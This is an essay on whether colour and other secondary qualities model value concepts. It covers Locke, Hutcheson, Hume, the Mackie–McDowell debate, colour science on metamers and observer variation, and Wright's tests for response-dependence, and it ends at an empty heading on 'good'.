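# Colour and Other Secondary Qualities as a Model for Value Concepts

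## What secondary qualities are and why values were compared to them

A secondary quality, such as colour, taste or smell, is understood as a thing's power to produce a certain experience in a perceiver. Philosophers contrast it with a primary quality, such as shape or mass, which a thing has regardless of how anyone perceives it. On this view, sugar is sweet because it can produce a certain taste in creatures with tongues like ours, whereas a sugar cube would be cubic even if no one could perceive it. Since the eighteenth century, some philosophers have thought that goodness, beauty, funniness and cruelty are more like sweetness than like shape.

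### Locke's division

The distinction between primary and secondary qualities took its classic form in John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). The physics of Locke's day explained bodies as collections of tiny particles that had size, shape and motion but no colour or taste. Locke used "quality" for any power in a thing to produce an idea in a mind, so a snowball has the qualities white, cold and round. Primary and secondary qualities are both powers in this sense, but only the ideas of primary qualities resemble their causes. The snowball looks round and is round, but nothing in it resembles white as we see it. We see white because the bulk and motion of its particles act on the eye. Locke therefore concluded that colours, tastes and smells are "nothing in the objects themselves, but powers to produce various sensations in us".

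Locke argued for this mostly by example. However often a grain of wheat is split, every part still has solidity, extension and shape. Pounding an almond turns its clean white dirty and its sweet taste oily, though the pestle only rearranges the parts. The same water can feel cold to one hand and warm to the other, but nothing feels like a cube to one hand and a globe to the other. Manna, a plant sap that people took as a laxative, produces sweetness through the palate and pain through the gut. Everyone agrees that the pain is not in the manna, and Locke asked why anyone should think the sweetness is.

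These examples make a good case that our sensations depend on us as well as on the object, but they do not settle whether the manna is sweet. Locke wrote that porphyry, a red and white stone, has no colour in the dark, but also that it keeps, day and night, a texture with the power to produce the sensation of red. The stone therefore loses its redness in the dark if redness is the sensation, but keeps it if redness is the power. Byrne and Hilbert write in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?* that Locke was arguably an eliminativist, someone who holds that objects have no colours. Antti Kauppinen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* (2021), reads Locke as placing secondary qualities in objects, as powers. Most philosophers who now use the term "secondary quality" mean the power. Powers are not mysterious. In another of Locke's examples, the sun has the power to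 whiten wax.

### From beauty to virtue

The Irish-born philosopher Francis Hutcheson applied the scheme to beauty. In *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), he classed "beauty" with "cold", "hot", "sweet" and "bitter" as names for perceptions in some mind, and could not see how anything would count as beautiful if no mind had a sense of beauty. He distinguished the response from its cause. The response is an immediate pleasure that no bribe can alter. People offered the whole world to admire an ugly shape may pretend to, but their sentiment will not change. He thought that the cause in human beings is uniformity amidst variety, and that a square pleases us more than an equilateral triangle because it has more variety and no less uniformity.

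Hutcheson did not expect this pattern to please every mind. He wrote that other animals may have senses "otherwise constituted than those of Men", and that a place we find loathsome may be a paradise to them. He also thought a being could probably perceive every colour, line and surface that we do without taking pleasure in any of them.

Three years later, in *Illustrations on the Moral Sense* (1728), Hutcheson treated moral approval in the same way. When we consider an action, we take in the outward motion and its tendency to make someone happy or miserable, and we infer the agent's feelings towards others. Our idea of all this represents something outside us, but the approval or disapproval that follows represents nothing external, and in this it is like the pleasure of harmony. Hutcheson insisted that virtue is still no less real than pleasure and pain.

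Hutcheson also considered the objection that a moral sense might become disordered and approve of vice, just as a sick palate dislikes good food. He replied that we name colours by our ordinary perceptions, "or those of others in good Health", and not by how things look to someone with jaundice. People can therefore be mistaken about colour even though it is a matter of sense. The reply is weaker for morals. A doctor can diagnose jaundice without asking what colour anything is, but Hutcheson confessed that he did not know what could correct a disordered moral sense, except reminding it of its former approvals and of the general sense of mankind.

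The most famous statement of the comparison is in Book III of David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Hume argued that someone who examines a wilful murder from every side will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is its vice, until they look within themselves and find a sentiment of disapproval. He therefore compared vice and virtue to colours and sounds, which philosophers of the time had come to regard as "perceptions in the mind" and not as qualities of objects. He considered this view a real advance in theory, but one with little or no influence on practice.

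Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume treated virtue as equivalent to "the power of producing love or pride". In the section *Of vice and virtue*, he wrote that nobody can define wit, that only taste can decide what has it, and that the power to please or displease is its "very essence". Treating vice as a power is different from treating it as a perception in the mind. If vice is a perception, a murder that nobody ever learns of has no vice in it, but if vice is a power, that murder is as vicious as any other, since anyone who did consider it would disapprove. Kauppinen notes that Hume's phrase "perceptions in the mind" invites a projectivist reading, on which virtue and colour exist only in the perceiver and we project them onto the world.

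Hume's account of how we correct our feelings fits the power reading better. A faithful servant may stir more affection in us than Marcus Brutus, the Roman politician, does when we read about him in a history book. We still do not judge the servant more admirable, since we know that Brutus would move us more if we were equally close to him. Similarly, a beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but we do not think it has become less beautiful. Hume thought that in such cases we judge from "steady and general points of view", so our judgment depends on what we would feel from a suitable position rather than on what we happen to feel.

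### Mackie's argument and McDowell's reply

The comparison returned in the 1980s as a reply to the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie argued that people using ordinary moral language claim to describe objective values, and that an objective value would need a demand for action built into it. On the usual reading, this means that recognising the value would be enough to make anyone feel moved to act. Mackie argued that nothing has such a feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* separates two strands of this argument, known as the argument from queerness. The metaphysical strand is that such values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe". The epistemological strand is that we would need an equally odd faculty to detect them. Mackie's conclusion, the error theory, is that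 people who call things good or wrong in this objective sense are sincerely trying to state facts, but failing.

Quarks and black holes are strange too, so strangeness alone would be a poor reason to disbelieve in something. *The Argument from Queerness* therefore reads the argument from queerness as an appeal to parsimony: we should not believe in objective values because our best scientific account of the world has no place for them.

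John McDowell replied to Mackie in *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985). Both thought that value strikes us as something in the world to which we are sensitive, and both rejected the idea that a fact, by definition, cannot engage the will. They disagreed about what would make this appearance correct. Mackie pictured a real value as existing independently of anyone's sensibility, as a shape does, yet somehow able to move the will. McDowell agreed that nobody can believe in that combination, but he blamed it on the assumption that primary qualities are the only model of what is real. According to a Japanese summary of the paper, *ジョン・マクダウェル「価値と二次性質」*, McDowell traced the assumption to Locke, whom Mackie followed in treating our everyday belief in coloured things as a mistake.

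Colour offers another model if we drop this assumption. A tomato in a closed refrigerator is red even when no one is looking at it, because it would look red to us in daylight. *Red, Riotous and Wrong* (McCauley 2007) quotes McDowell's phrase that colours are "not brutely there", meaning that they depend on our having the kind of senses we have, though not on any particular experience. If cruelty is like that, we can explain why it moves us, because recognising it draws on a sensibility that already includes our feelings and our will. McCauley counts this as one of the main attractions of the view, since it lets a moral judgement be true and still move the person who makes it.

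Philosophers dispute how far the reply succeeds. López de Sa (2006) argues in *Values vs. secondary qualities* that on one reading McDowell vindicates realism about value but does not answer Mackie, while on the other he answers Mackie but puts that realism at risk. The trouble might be that Mackie could grant that things have powers to horrify and delight us, but say that he was denying the existence of values with authority over every agent. Patkowski, in a thesis on McDowell, treats the colour model only as a way "to get a foot in the door", with the real argument for objective value coming later. That seems the fairer reading, because the reply removes one of Mackie's premises but does not show that anything is good or cruel. McDowell himself also distinguished values from colours, noting that a cruel act merits our horror, whereas a tomato merely causes us to see red.

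Other reasons for the comparison do not come from Mackie. One is the variety of things we call wrong. Kauppinen cites the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who lists lying, stealing, polluting, insulting and many other acts, and asks what they have in common apart from our disapproval. A utilitarian can answer that they all lower total welfare. Kauppinen responds that a feature that makes acts wrong need not be wrongness itself, just as Hutcheson could say that uniformity amidst variety causes our sense of beauty without being beauty. This distinction also explains how a utilitarian and a follower of Kant can disagree about what is wrong although both understand the word.

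### The basic equation

Philosophers now call concepts of this sort response-dependent, meaning that whether they correctly apply depends on how certain creatures would respond under certain conditions. They usually express this with a formula called the basic equation: "x is F if and only if responders S would give response R to x in conditions C". For example, a joke is funny if and only if people with a sense of humour like ours would find it amusing on first hearing it told well.

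The responders are the creatures whose reactions count, here people with a human sense of humour, not infants or horses. The response is amusement rather than laughter, since tickling also makes people laugh. The conditions exclude bad delivery, a language the audience cannot follow, and settings such as funerals. A joke that its author has never told anyone can still be funny, just as the tomato in the refrigerator is still red. The colour version that Byrne and Hilbert discuss has the same three slots: green is the disposition to cause visual experiences of a certain kind, in perceivers of a certain kind, in conditions of a certain kind.

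The form by itself commits a theory to little. Kauppinen points out that it would allow even a theory that makes an action wrong just in case J. Edgar Hoover, the long-time head of the FBI, would snicker at it on waking up. Serious theories appeal to the responses of people as they are, people with better information, or virtuous people. Anyone can also make an equation of this form trivially true by picking responders and conditions that guarantee the right answer. Perfect detectors of circles, in perfect conditions for detecting circles, would call a shape circular exactly when it is, but that does not make circularity depend on anyone's response.

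The philosopher Elijah Millgram, whose argument McCauley sets out, found a case in which the slots matter a great deal. A joke no longer amuses us by the hundredth telling, and we may say that it isn't funny anymore. People also get used to horrors, so if evil is a power to horrify us, the hundredth holocaust would seem to be less evil than the first. McCauley answers that the responders who count in morals are people with a well-developed moral sensibility, whose horror would not wear off, and adds that moral situations do not repeat themselves as knock-knock jokes do. The point about repetition is weak, because people grow numb to atrocities that differ in almost every detail. The point about responders is better, but it uses a moral standard to choose them, so the equation can no longer explain moral standards without assuming one.

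The comparison raises three questions. Do concepts such as "red" survive science, or did physics and physiology show that nothing is red? Are value concepts secondary-quality concepts too? And would a mind without our feelings have any use for value concepts? Hume was worried about other minds in March 1740, when he wrote to Hutcheson that he wished he could avoid the conclusion that morality, if sentiment determines it, "regards only human Nature & human Life". He asked how we can ascribe sentiments to superior beings when we have no experience of what they feel. The same question applies to an intelligent alien or an AI system.

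## Evidence from colour science: what physics and physiology did to colour

Locke knew that the colours we see depend on our eyes as well as on objects, but he could not say much about what either contributes. Colour scientists now can. Almost everyone who argues about the nature of colour accepts the scientists' account, but they disagree about which part of it, if any, describes redness itself.

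### How a surface comes to look coloured

A source of light, such as the sun or a lamp, emits a certain amount of power at each wavelength. Human eyes respond to wavelengths between about 400 and 700 nanometres (billionths of a metre). A surface absorbs some of the light that falls on it and reflects the rest. Its reflectance is the proportion it reflects at each wavelength, so the light that reaches the eye is the source's power multiplied by the reflectance at each wavelength. A ripe tomato looks red in daylight because it absorbs most of the shorter wavelengths and reflects many of the longer ones.

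Inside the eye, the light passes through the lens and then, near the centre of the retina, through the yellow macular pigment. Both absorb mainly short wavelengths. The remaining light reaches the cones, the receptors we use in daylight. Each of the three types of cone has a pigment that absorbs some wavelengths more readily than others. Stockman and Rider (2023), in *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities*, put the peaks of these pigments at 551.9 nanometres for the long-wavelength (L) cones, 529.8 for the middle-wavelength (M) cones and 416.9 for the short-wavelength (S) cones. In a living eye the peaks are at longer wavelengths, because the lens and the macular pigment absorb some of the shorter ones first. An essay in Boston Review gives about 565 nanometres for the L cones. Light of that wavelength looks greenish yellow, so the L cones are not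 detectors of red.

A cone is more likely to absorb a photon whose wavelength is near the cone's peak sensitivity, but every photon it absorbs has the same effect. A dim light near the peak can therefore produce the same response as a brighter light further from the peak. The brain gets information about wavelength only by comparing the responses of different types of cone. Orange light of 600 nanometres, for example, produces a strong response in the L cones, a weaker one in the M cones and almost none in the S cones.

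The visual system begins comparing cone signals in the retina, where one type of cone excites certain cells and another type inhibits them. Vision scientists call this opponent processing. *Pattern forming mechanisms of color vision* describes two channels, one that sets L cones against M cones and one that sets S cones against L and M cones together. These channels resemble the opposed pairs of colours, red and green, and blue and yellow, that Ewald Hering proposed in the nineteenth century, but the resemblance does not show that they are the same. Hering noticed that some hues look pure. Every orange looks somewhat red and somewhat yellow, but there is a green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish. Philosophers and scientists call it unique green, and there is also a unique red, yellow and blue.

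The channels do not match Hering's pairs. According to *Sex and vision II*, the lights that balance these cells are not the lights that people pick out as unique hues, so later stages of the visual system must process the signals again. Researchers have not agreed on where or how this happens. If the channels did match, we could define unique green as the green light that leaves the blue-yellow channel in balance. Because they don't, physiology for now offers no independent test of which light is really unique green.

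### Different lights, same colour

Because the eye reduces a whole spectrum to the responses of three types of cone, physically different lights can have exactly the same effect on it. Colour scientists call such lights metamers. In an invented example with only four wavelengths, two surfaces under the same lamp reflect lights P and Q, whose powers at the four wavelengths are (4, 1, 5, 1) and (1, 7, 1, 3). Each of the eye's three receptors, A, B and C, multiplies the power at each wavelength by its sensitivity there and adds up the results.

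| Receptor | Sensitivities | Total for P | Total for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 8 + 1 = 9 | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| B | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 | 7 + 2 + 3 = 12 |
| C | (0, 0, 1, 2) | 5 + 2 = 7 | 1 + 6 = 7 |

P is strongest at the third wavelength and Q at the second, but each receptor gives the same total for both. The rest of the visual system receives only these totals, so it cannot distinguish the surfaces, and they look the same colour.

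Another responder's B receptor might be half as sensitive at the third wavelength, with sensitivities of (0, 1, 1, 1). That receptor's totals would be 7 for P and 11 for Q, so the surfaces would not match for this responder. They also stop matching for the original responder if the lamp's power at the first wavelength doubles. Both surfaces then reflect twice as much light there, and the A receptor's totals are 17 for one surface and 11 for the other. Neither surface has changed in either case. Whether they match depends on the responder and the conditions, two of the slots in the basic equation.

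Real metamers are common. Stockman and Rider's example is a yellow light that matches a mixture of red and green lights. Colour television depends on such matches. A canary and a good photograph of it can also look the same yellow, although feathers and printing ink produce that look by different physical means.

Eighteenth-century researchers knew that mixtures of three lights could produce all the colours, and some concluded that there were three kinds of light. Early in the nineteenth century, Thomas Young realised that the explanation could instead be three kinds of receptor in the eye.

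### The standard observer

*Deriving the cone fundamentals* (Wandell, Goossens and Brainard, 2024) traces modern colour measurement to Young's idea and to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's colour-matching experiments, in which a person adjusts three coloured lights until their mixture matches a test light. These matches differ from person to person, so anyone measuring colour has to decide whose matches to use.

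The International Commission on Illumination (CIE, from its French name) made such a decision in 1931. It averaged the results of two sets of matching experiments and published a table that gives, for each wavelength, the amounts of three primary lights that a hypothetical average person, the standard observer, would need for a match. An instrument can record a light's power at each wavelength, apply the weights in the table and add up the results, as in the invented example. If two lights have the same three totals, they match for the standard observer, and nobody has to look at them to check. The table determines which lights match, but not how they look.

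The CIE made colour matching publicly measurable by choosing a standard observer, but it could have chosen a different one. It later adopted another for larger patches of colour, because the 1931 observer did not work well for them. Cohen (2009), in *The Red and the Real*, argues that such standards are stipulations for mathematical and industrial purposes, and cites an estimate that the 1931 observer differs significantly from perhaps 90% of actual people. More recent CIE standards, based on the cones, also describe an average. Their L-cone curve combines two versions of the L pigment, in proportions of 56 to 44, because both are common among people with normal colour vision. The two versions peak 2.7 nanometres apart.

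### How far normal perceivers differ

Other differences between normal eyes are larger. Stockman and Rider report that the density of the lens pigment varies by about 25% either side of the average, even among people under thirty. The macular pigment varies far more. At 460 nanometres, a bluish wavelength, it is fully transparent in some people, but at the highest densities Stockman and Rider cite, it lets through only about 6% of the light.

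People also differ in which light they pick out as unique green. Hansen (2016), in *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation*, gives figures for 50 normal perceivers:

| Wavelength chosen as unique green | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 490 nm | 5 |
| 500 nm | 11 |
| 503 nm | 15 |
| 507 nm | 12 |
| 513 nm | 5 |
| 517 nm | 2 |

No more than 15 of the 50 people chose the same light as unique green, so whichever light we called unique green, at least 35 of them chose a different one. Across studies, choices range from 490 to 555 nanometres. This range overlaps the ranges for unique blue (458 to 495) and unique yellow (544 to 594), so a light of 492 nanometres could look pure green to one normal perceiver and pure blue to another.

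This variation is easy to exaggerate. People who disagree about which green is pure still agree that grass is green and tomatoes are red. But they do disagree about exact shades, and neither side has defective vision.

### Eliminativism and Johnston's five beliefs

These facts allow four main readings. Colours may be dispositions to look certain ways, physical types of reflectance, or relations to particular perceivers, or they may not exist.

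Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, gives a useful way of comparing them. He lists five beliefs that have some claim to be central to our idea of a colour, and illustrates them with canary yellow:

- **Paradigms:** some of the things we take to be clear examples of canary yellow, such as some canaries, really are canary yellow.
- **Explanation:** a thing's being canary yellow sometimes causes us to see it as canary yellow.
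- **Unity:** canary yellow has a fixed place among the shades. For example, it is not a shade of blue.
- **Availability:** we can be justified in believing that something is canary yellow just by looking at it.
- **Revelation:** seeing canary yellow in the normal way fully reveals what canary yellow is.

Johnston argues that Explanation, the claim that colours cause our colour experiences, and Revelation, the claim that those experiences fully reveal the nature of colours, cannot both be true. The causes science has found are the microphysical properties of surfaces, their reflectances, or dispositions to look coloured that rest on these. Seeing a canary teaches us almost nothing about reflectance. Dispositions fit Revelation better, because an experience can show us what a disposition to produce that experience is. But a canary's yellow does not look like a relation between the bird and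 its viewers, and Revelation implies that it would if it were one.

The best argument for eliminativism, the view that nothing is coloured, relies on Galen Strawson's claim, quoted by Johnston, that colour words name properties whose whole nature experience can reveal. If Strawson is right, and no such property causes us to see anything, we have no reason to think that canaries or anything else are coloured. Many colour scientists accept this conclusion, and recent textbooks describe colours as "constructed by the brain". Byrne and Hilbert list several modern philosophers who have accepted eliminativism, including Mackie, who also denied objective values.

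Johnston replies that we can go on talking about colours without keeping all five beliefs. Byrne and Hilbert illustrate this with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Relativity showed that no two distant events are simultaneous in the absolute sense people had taken for granted, but it is still true that people whistle while they work, because something close enough to the old idea of simultaneity was left. Similarly, there is no colour if Revelation has to be true of it, but there may be something that fits the other four beliefs. This is a good reply unless Revelation is non-negotiable, and it is hard to see why it should be, since most people who use colour words have never considered it.

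### Colours as dispositions

Johnston argued in 1992 that dispositions to look coloured are the best candidates for being the colours. His main argument relies on Unity and Availability. We know without help from science that canary yellow is not a shade of blue. But if canary yellow is the physical property that makes things look canary yellow, it could turn out to resemble the physical properties behind the various blues as closely as they resemble one another. We could rule this out by stipulating that no physical property counts as canary yellow unless it stands in the right similarity relations to the others. But then someone who understood the definition would need laboratory results, and not just a look, to tell that a canary is yellow. Dispositions avoid both problems. If teal and turquoise are dispositions to look certain ways, they are similar because the looks are similar, and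 we can see that they are.

One objection concerns an imaginary chameleon that is green in the dark but blushes red whenever someone is about to look at it, so it is green even when it would look red if we looked. Johnston answers that a disposition is more than a fact about what would happen. A glass with packing inside it may not break when struck, but it is still fragile, because the packing only prevents its fragility from showing. In the same way, the chameleon's skin is disposed to look green, but its blushing keeps that disposition from showing. Rhodopsin, the light-sensitive chemical in the rods our eyes use in dim light, behaves similarly. It is crimson in the dark but turns yellow and then transparent as light strikes it.

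A more common objection is that colours do not look like dispositions. Byrne, in *Do Colours Look Like Dispositions?*, quotes Paul Boghossian and David Velleman, who say that when we switch on the light in a dark room, the colours seem to have been there all along. If they were dispositions, Boghossian and Velleman argue, they would seem to come on with the light, as a lamp does. Johnston partly agrees, but points out that some colours do look like relations, such as the shifting colours on the back of a compact disc, which plainly depend on where we stand.

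Byrne accepts that we cannot tell just by looking that colours are dispositions, but denies that this is evidence against the theory that they are. Alcohol does not look like CH3CH2OH, but that is what it is. The objection depends on Revelation, which Byrne divides into two claims. Infallibility is the claim that if a colour's nature seems to be a certain way, it is that way. Self-Intimation is the claim that if a colour's nature is a certain way, it seems to be that way. Only Self-Intimation would count against the dispositional theory, and it is much less plausible than Infallibility. Self-Intimation would also rule out every other informative theory of what colours are. Byrne therefore answers the objection, but gives no reason to think that colours are dispositions.

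Byrne and Hilbert think Johnston's own reasons for the dispositional theory are also inadequate. Johnston held that we want sight to acquaint us with the colours themselves, and that we should adjust our colour concepts so that it does. They compare this to a man who wants Lara to love him, discovers that Lara is fictional, and starts calling his actual admirer Lara. They also point out that canaries, yellow taxis and legal notepads all visibly seem to share some property. If any property is canary yellow, it is that one, and Johnston does not show that it is a disposition to affect us. Johnston, who also devised the missing-explanation argument against tying ordinary concepts to responses, later gave up the dispositional theory.

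### Colours as physical types

Byrne and Hilbert defend the view that colours are ways of reflecting light. On this view a lemon is yellow because of how its surface changes the light that falls on it, whether or not the lemon affects a perceiver. The theory correctly implies that the shy chameleon is green while it is unobserved in the dark, because its skin is then disposed to reflect light as green things do. It also allows for colours that bees can see and we cannot, since our eyes are insensitive to countless ways of reflecting light.

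The best argument for physicalism comes from how scientists study vision. The light reaching the eye from a lemon changes greatly between noon and candlelight, but the lemon still looks yellow. Byrne and Hilbert note that most vision scientists explain such facts by treating cells in the visual system as encoding features of the environment, such as illumination and reflectance. As far as Byrne and Hilbert can tell, none of these scientists describes the cells as encoding a disposition to affect those same cells. If colour is what colour vision detects, reflectance is the natural candidate.

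Metamers complicate this picture. A canary's feathers and a photograph of them have different reflectances, so canary yellow must be a broad type that includes both, rather than one particular reflectance. In the invented example, P and Q both belong to the class of lights that give totals of 9, 12 and 7 with those weights, and they would belong to it even if no eye had ever existed. But nobody would have picked out this class without starting from a particular eye, and the responder with a different B receptor would pick out other classes. The physicalist can consistently say that our eyes determine which physical types interest us without making those types any less physical, though the responder then has a larger role in the account than the word "physical" suggests.

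### Colours as relations to perceivers

Variation between normal perceivers is harder for a physicalist to handle. One person may see a chip as unique green while another sees it as slightly bluish. C. L. Hardin, whose *Color for Philosophers* brought these data to philosophers' attention, argued that there could be no grounds for favouring either perceiver. If so, since the chip cannot be both unique green and slightly bluish, it is neither, and it takes little further argument to conclude that nothing is coloured.

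Cohen starts from the same data and concludes instead that both people are right. One object produces different colour experiences, and there is no good reason to say that only one of them is accurate. It is better to accept them all than to choose arbitrarily, and treating colours as relations is the best way to do this without contradiction. The chip is unique green for one perceiver and bluish green for the other, just as someone can be both a mother and a daughter. Unlike the usual dispositional theory, relationalism does not select one class of normal perceivers. But it is close to Johnston's dispositional theory, which also made colours relative to perceivers and conditions. Johnston applied his theory to a printed patch that looks red at reading distance and like yellow and magenta dots from close up.

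Cohen applies the same reasoning to other species and to different backgrounds. Some pairs of surfaces look the same colour to humans but not to pigeons, which have at least four colour channels, and he thinks preferring our own view would be chauvinism. A grey square looks darker on a light background than on a dark one. Blocking out the background with a tube is not a good test of a thing's true colour, because brown things seen this way look orange or yellow, so nothing would count as brown.

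Physicalists such as Michael Tye reply that one perceiver may be right even if we can never find out which. Cohen, in *Redder and Realer*, agrees that this is true of some disagreements, such as whether a glass contains water. It would be absurd to say the same of others, such as whether a joke is funny, or how fast a car is moving when the speakers are moving at different velocities. Cohen thinks centuries of failure to find a privileged perceiver are evidence that disagreements about colour are of the second kind.

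Mario Gómez-Torrente, whose proposal Hansen discusses, tries to accept both perceivers' judgements without making colours relational. Two people can disagree about whether water at 35 degrees is hot because they set different standards on the same temperature scale, and perhaps people also set different standards for "green" on a single physical scale. Hansen raises the difficulty that people also disagree about which of two lights is greener. Someone who picks 500 nanometres as unique green will find that light greener than one of 510, while someone who picks 510 will find the opposite. By contrast, nobody can correctly deny that 40 degrees is hotter than 35. Hansen still thinks an objective account of colour can answer this difficulty.

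Relationalism also has difficulty explaining disagreement. If the chip is bluish for you and not for me, we are not contradicting each other, although it may feel as if we are, and surveys can test how ordinary people see such disputes. Cohen answers that colour words are coarser than colour vision. On his account, when we call a lemon yellow, we mean that it is yellow for the perceivers and conditions that matter in the conversation, so two speakers can still contradict each other. This works when someone with jaundice is talking to people with normal vision. Its implications are less clear when two people with normal vision disagree about a chip, and Cohen concedes that such cases are hard.

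### How much science settled

Young's work is a clear example of science relocating something. People had located the threefold nature of colour mixing in light, but it turned out to belong to the eye. Science has not relocated colour itself in quite this way. But scientists found that they can explain why a lemon looks yellow without supposing that its surface has a simple yellow quality just like the one we seem to see. They also found that we cannot say which lights match without specifying a responder, and that normal responders differ. Every reading has to accommodate these discoveries.

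All sides can agree that a lemon has a certain reflectance, a disposition to look yellow to most of us, and perhaps a disposition to look some other way to pigeons. No measurement of the lemon would show which of these properties deserves the name "yellow", or whether any does. Johnston concluded that human interests have to guide the choice. Byrne and Hilbert grant that colours might be dispositions to look coloured, but complain that the theory's main fault is "not falsity, but insipidity". Tomatoes are obviously disposed to look red, and identifying that disposition with redness would not show that the world is subjective in any interesting way. The dispute is not only about words, however, because the theories differ over whether a perfect physical copy of a tomato must have the tomato's colour. It must if colours are reflectance types, but it need not if colours are relations to perceivers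 and the copy has different perceivers.

The slogan that science relocated colour without eliminating it therefore goes beyond the science. The evidence supports the claim that colours exist much better than the claim that they are not where common sense puts them. To say that science did not eliminate colour, we have to give up Revelation, and there is a good case for doing so. To say that science relocated colour, we also have to reject physicalism, which leaves colour on the surfaces of objects, and primitivism. *What is Colour?* (Macdonald 2015) defends primitivism, the view that colours are genuine properties of surfaces that we cannot reduce to reflectances or to dispositions to affect us.

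The comparison with value may not require colour itself to depend on our responses. Macdonald, discussing Philip Pettit, points out that a concept can depend on our responses even if the property it names does not. Pettit thinks our concept of water depends on them in this way, though water itself would be the same without us. "Red" could likewise be a response-dependent concept even if redness is a type of reflectance, and metamers give some reason to think the concept is response-dependent. We group the colour of a canary's feathers with that of a photograph of them because both affect eyes like ours in a similar way, and a creature with different receptors might have no reason to group them.

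## Conceptual analysis: how to tell whether a concept depends on responses

Metamers suggest that our concept of red depends on the responses of eyes like ours. But we also learn about shapes by looking, and almost nobody thinks "square" is a response-dependent concept. A test for response-dependence therefore has to do more than find a link between a concept and our responses.

### What a basic equation leaves open

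Philosophers write the basic equation formally as follows, for any thing x and any subject S:

F(x) ↔ (C(S) → R(S, x))

A thing x is F if and only if S would give response R to x if S were in conditions C. *Response-Dependence*, David Yates's 2008 survey of the literature, applies this schema to two concepts. A thing is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to normal people in normal conditions, and square if and only if it is disposed to look square to them in those conditions.

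Both equations seem to be true, or near enough, so we cannot conclude that a concept is response-dependent just because its basic equation is true. "If and only if" means that two facts go together, but it does not specify which explains the other.

The classic example is in Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it. Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes the act pious, while Socrates thinks the gods love it because it is already pious. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this a disagreement about the order of determination. On his account, our best judgements, those we make in good conditions, may determine a concept's extension (the set of things it applies to), or they may only track an extension fixed by something else. Wright thinks they determine which things are red but only track which things are square.

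Some theorists include the order of determination in the formula. *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility* (Carty 2024) gives response-dependent theories of moral responsibility the form "if and only if, and because". The words "and because" state the order, but a theorist still has to show that it is the right one.

### Wright's tests

Wright's main test is whether we can know the equation a priori, by reflecting on the concept, without observation or experiment. Jeff Speaks (2004) explains why this matters in the lecture notes *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge*. If we could learn only from experience that our best judgements about colour are correct, we could coherently imagine that something was red although everyone well placed to judge would deny it. We would then be imagining that something other than our judgements fixes which things are red.

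A concept can easily pass this test if we describe the people and conditions as whatever it takes to get the right answer, as with the perfect circle detectors. Wright therefore requires a substantial description, one that does not guarantee success by definition. If we specify good light, a plain view and statistically normal people, the equation for "square" may still be true, but we can no longer know it a priori.

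Ali Hossein Khani's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two further requirements. First, the description of the conditions under which we judge must not presuppose any facts about which things are F, since our judgements are supposed to settle those facts. Second, there must be no better explanation of why the equation passes the other tests than that our judgements settle the facts. Pain shows why Wright needs the second requirement. If I have the concept of pain, then I am in pain if and only if I judge that I am. This looks substantial and a priori, but the explanation is that I cannot fail to notice my pain, not that my judgement creates it.

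Wright also changed the equation itself, because the basic equation gives the wrong answer about cases like the shy chameleon, which is green in the dark although nobody would judge it green in good conditions. Wright's solution was to move the conditions to the front:

C(S) → (F(x) ↔ S judges that x is F)

He called this a provisional equation. It applies only to things that someone is observing in good conditions, so it avoids a wrong answer about the chameleon in the dark. But it also leaves out the tomato in the closed refrigerator. Johnston holds that the chameleon's skin keeps a disposition that its blushing hides. His view is better here because it also explains why the unseen tomato is red.

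The response in the provisional equation is a judgement, not a sensation. Wright thought that responses such as nausea and amusement were not rich enough for subjects such as morality, politics and meaning.

### Red, square and funny

Wright describes the conditions for "red" in detail. The surface must be in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in light like that found "out-of-doors and out-of-shadow at noon on a cloudy summer's day". The observer must be attentive, have statistically normal eyesight, understand the concept, and have no doubt that all these conditions hold. "Red" passes the test because none of these conditions refers to the surface's colour, and because anyone who understands "red" seems to know, without doing an experiment, that what such observers judge to be red in such conditions is red.

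The result does not extend to exact shades. Wright's equation applies to every normal observer, but normal observers pick different lights as unique green, so the equation would imply that the same light both is and is not unique green. To avoid the contradiction, we would have to specify a narrower group of observers or say that the light is unique green only for some people.

The conditions for judging whether something is square are harder to list than those for judging its colour. One look is enough to judge a colour, but a square table top can look like a trapezium from one end, so we may have to walk around it. The table must also keep its shape while we do, and if we add this to the conditions, we presuppose facts about its shape. Wright saw that we could avoid this problem by having several people look at the table from different sides at the same moment and pool their judgements.

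Measurement is a more serious problem. A square has four equal sides and four right angles, and we can check both with instruments. If careful measurements and careful looking disagree, we trust the measurements. Wright calls the usual agreement between looks and measurements a "deep fact of experience", something we had to discover. The equation for "square" is therefore not a priori, and our judgements only track shape.

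Colour scientists also have instruments, but these depend on human responses in a way that rulers don't. The CIE's tables have to agree with the colour matches people make, whereas nobody would replace a ruler because squares measured with it looked wrong to most people.

Speaks lists "humorous", along with "fashionable" and "nauseating", among the concepts that most plausibly depend on our responses. To apply the tests to "funny", we could take ordinary adults as the responders and keep the earlier conditions, such as a first hearing and a good delivery. This description is substantial and does not presuppose that any particular joke is funny. We also could not use an instrument to prove the audience wrong. If nearly everyone in these conditions is amused, it seems to follow that the joke is funny.

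A critic may object that most people laugh at rubbish. We could answer by choosing people with a good sense of humour, but if that means people who are amused by what is really funny, we have given another "whatever it takes" description. "Funny" therefore passes when it means "amusing", but not when it means "worth laughing at". In *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, Alex King similarly distinguishes theories about the responses people are disposed to have from theories about fitting responses. King argues that the second kind has advantages but also its own problems.

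### Where "good" strains the tests

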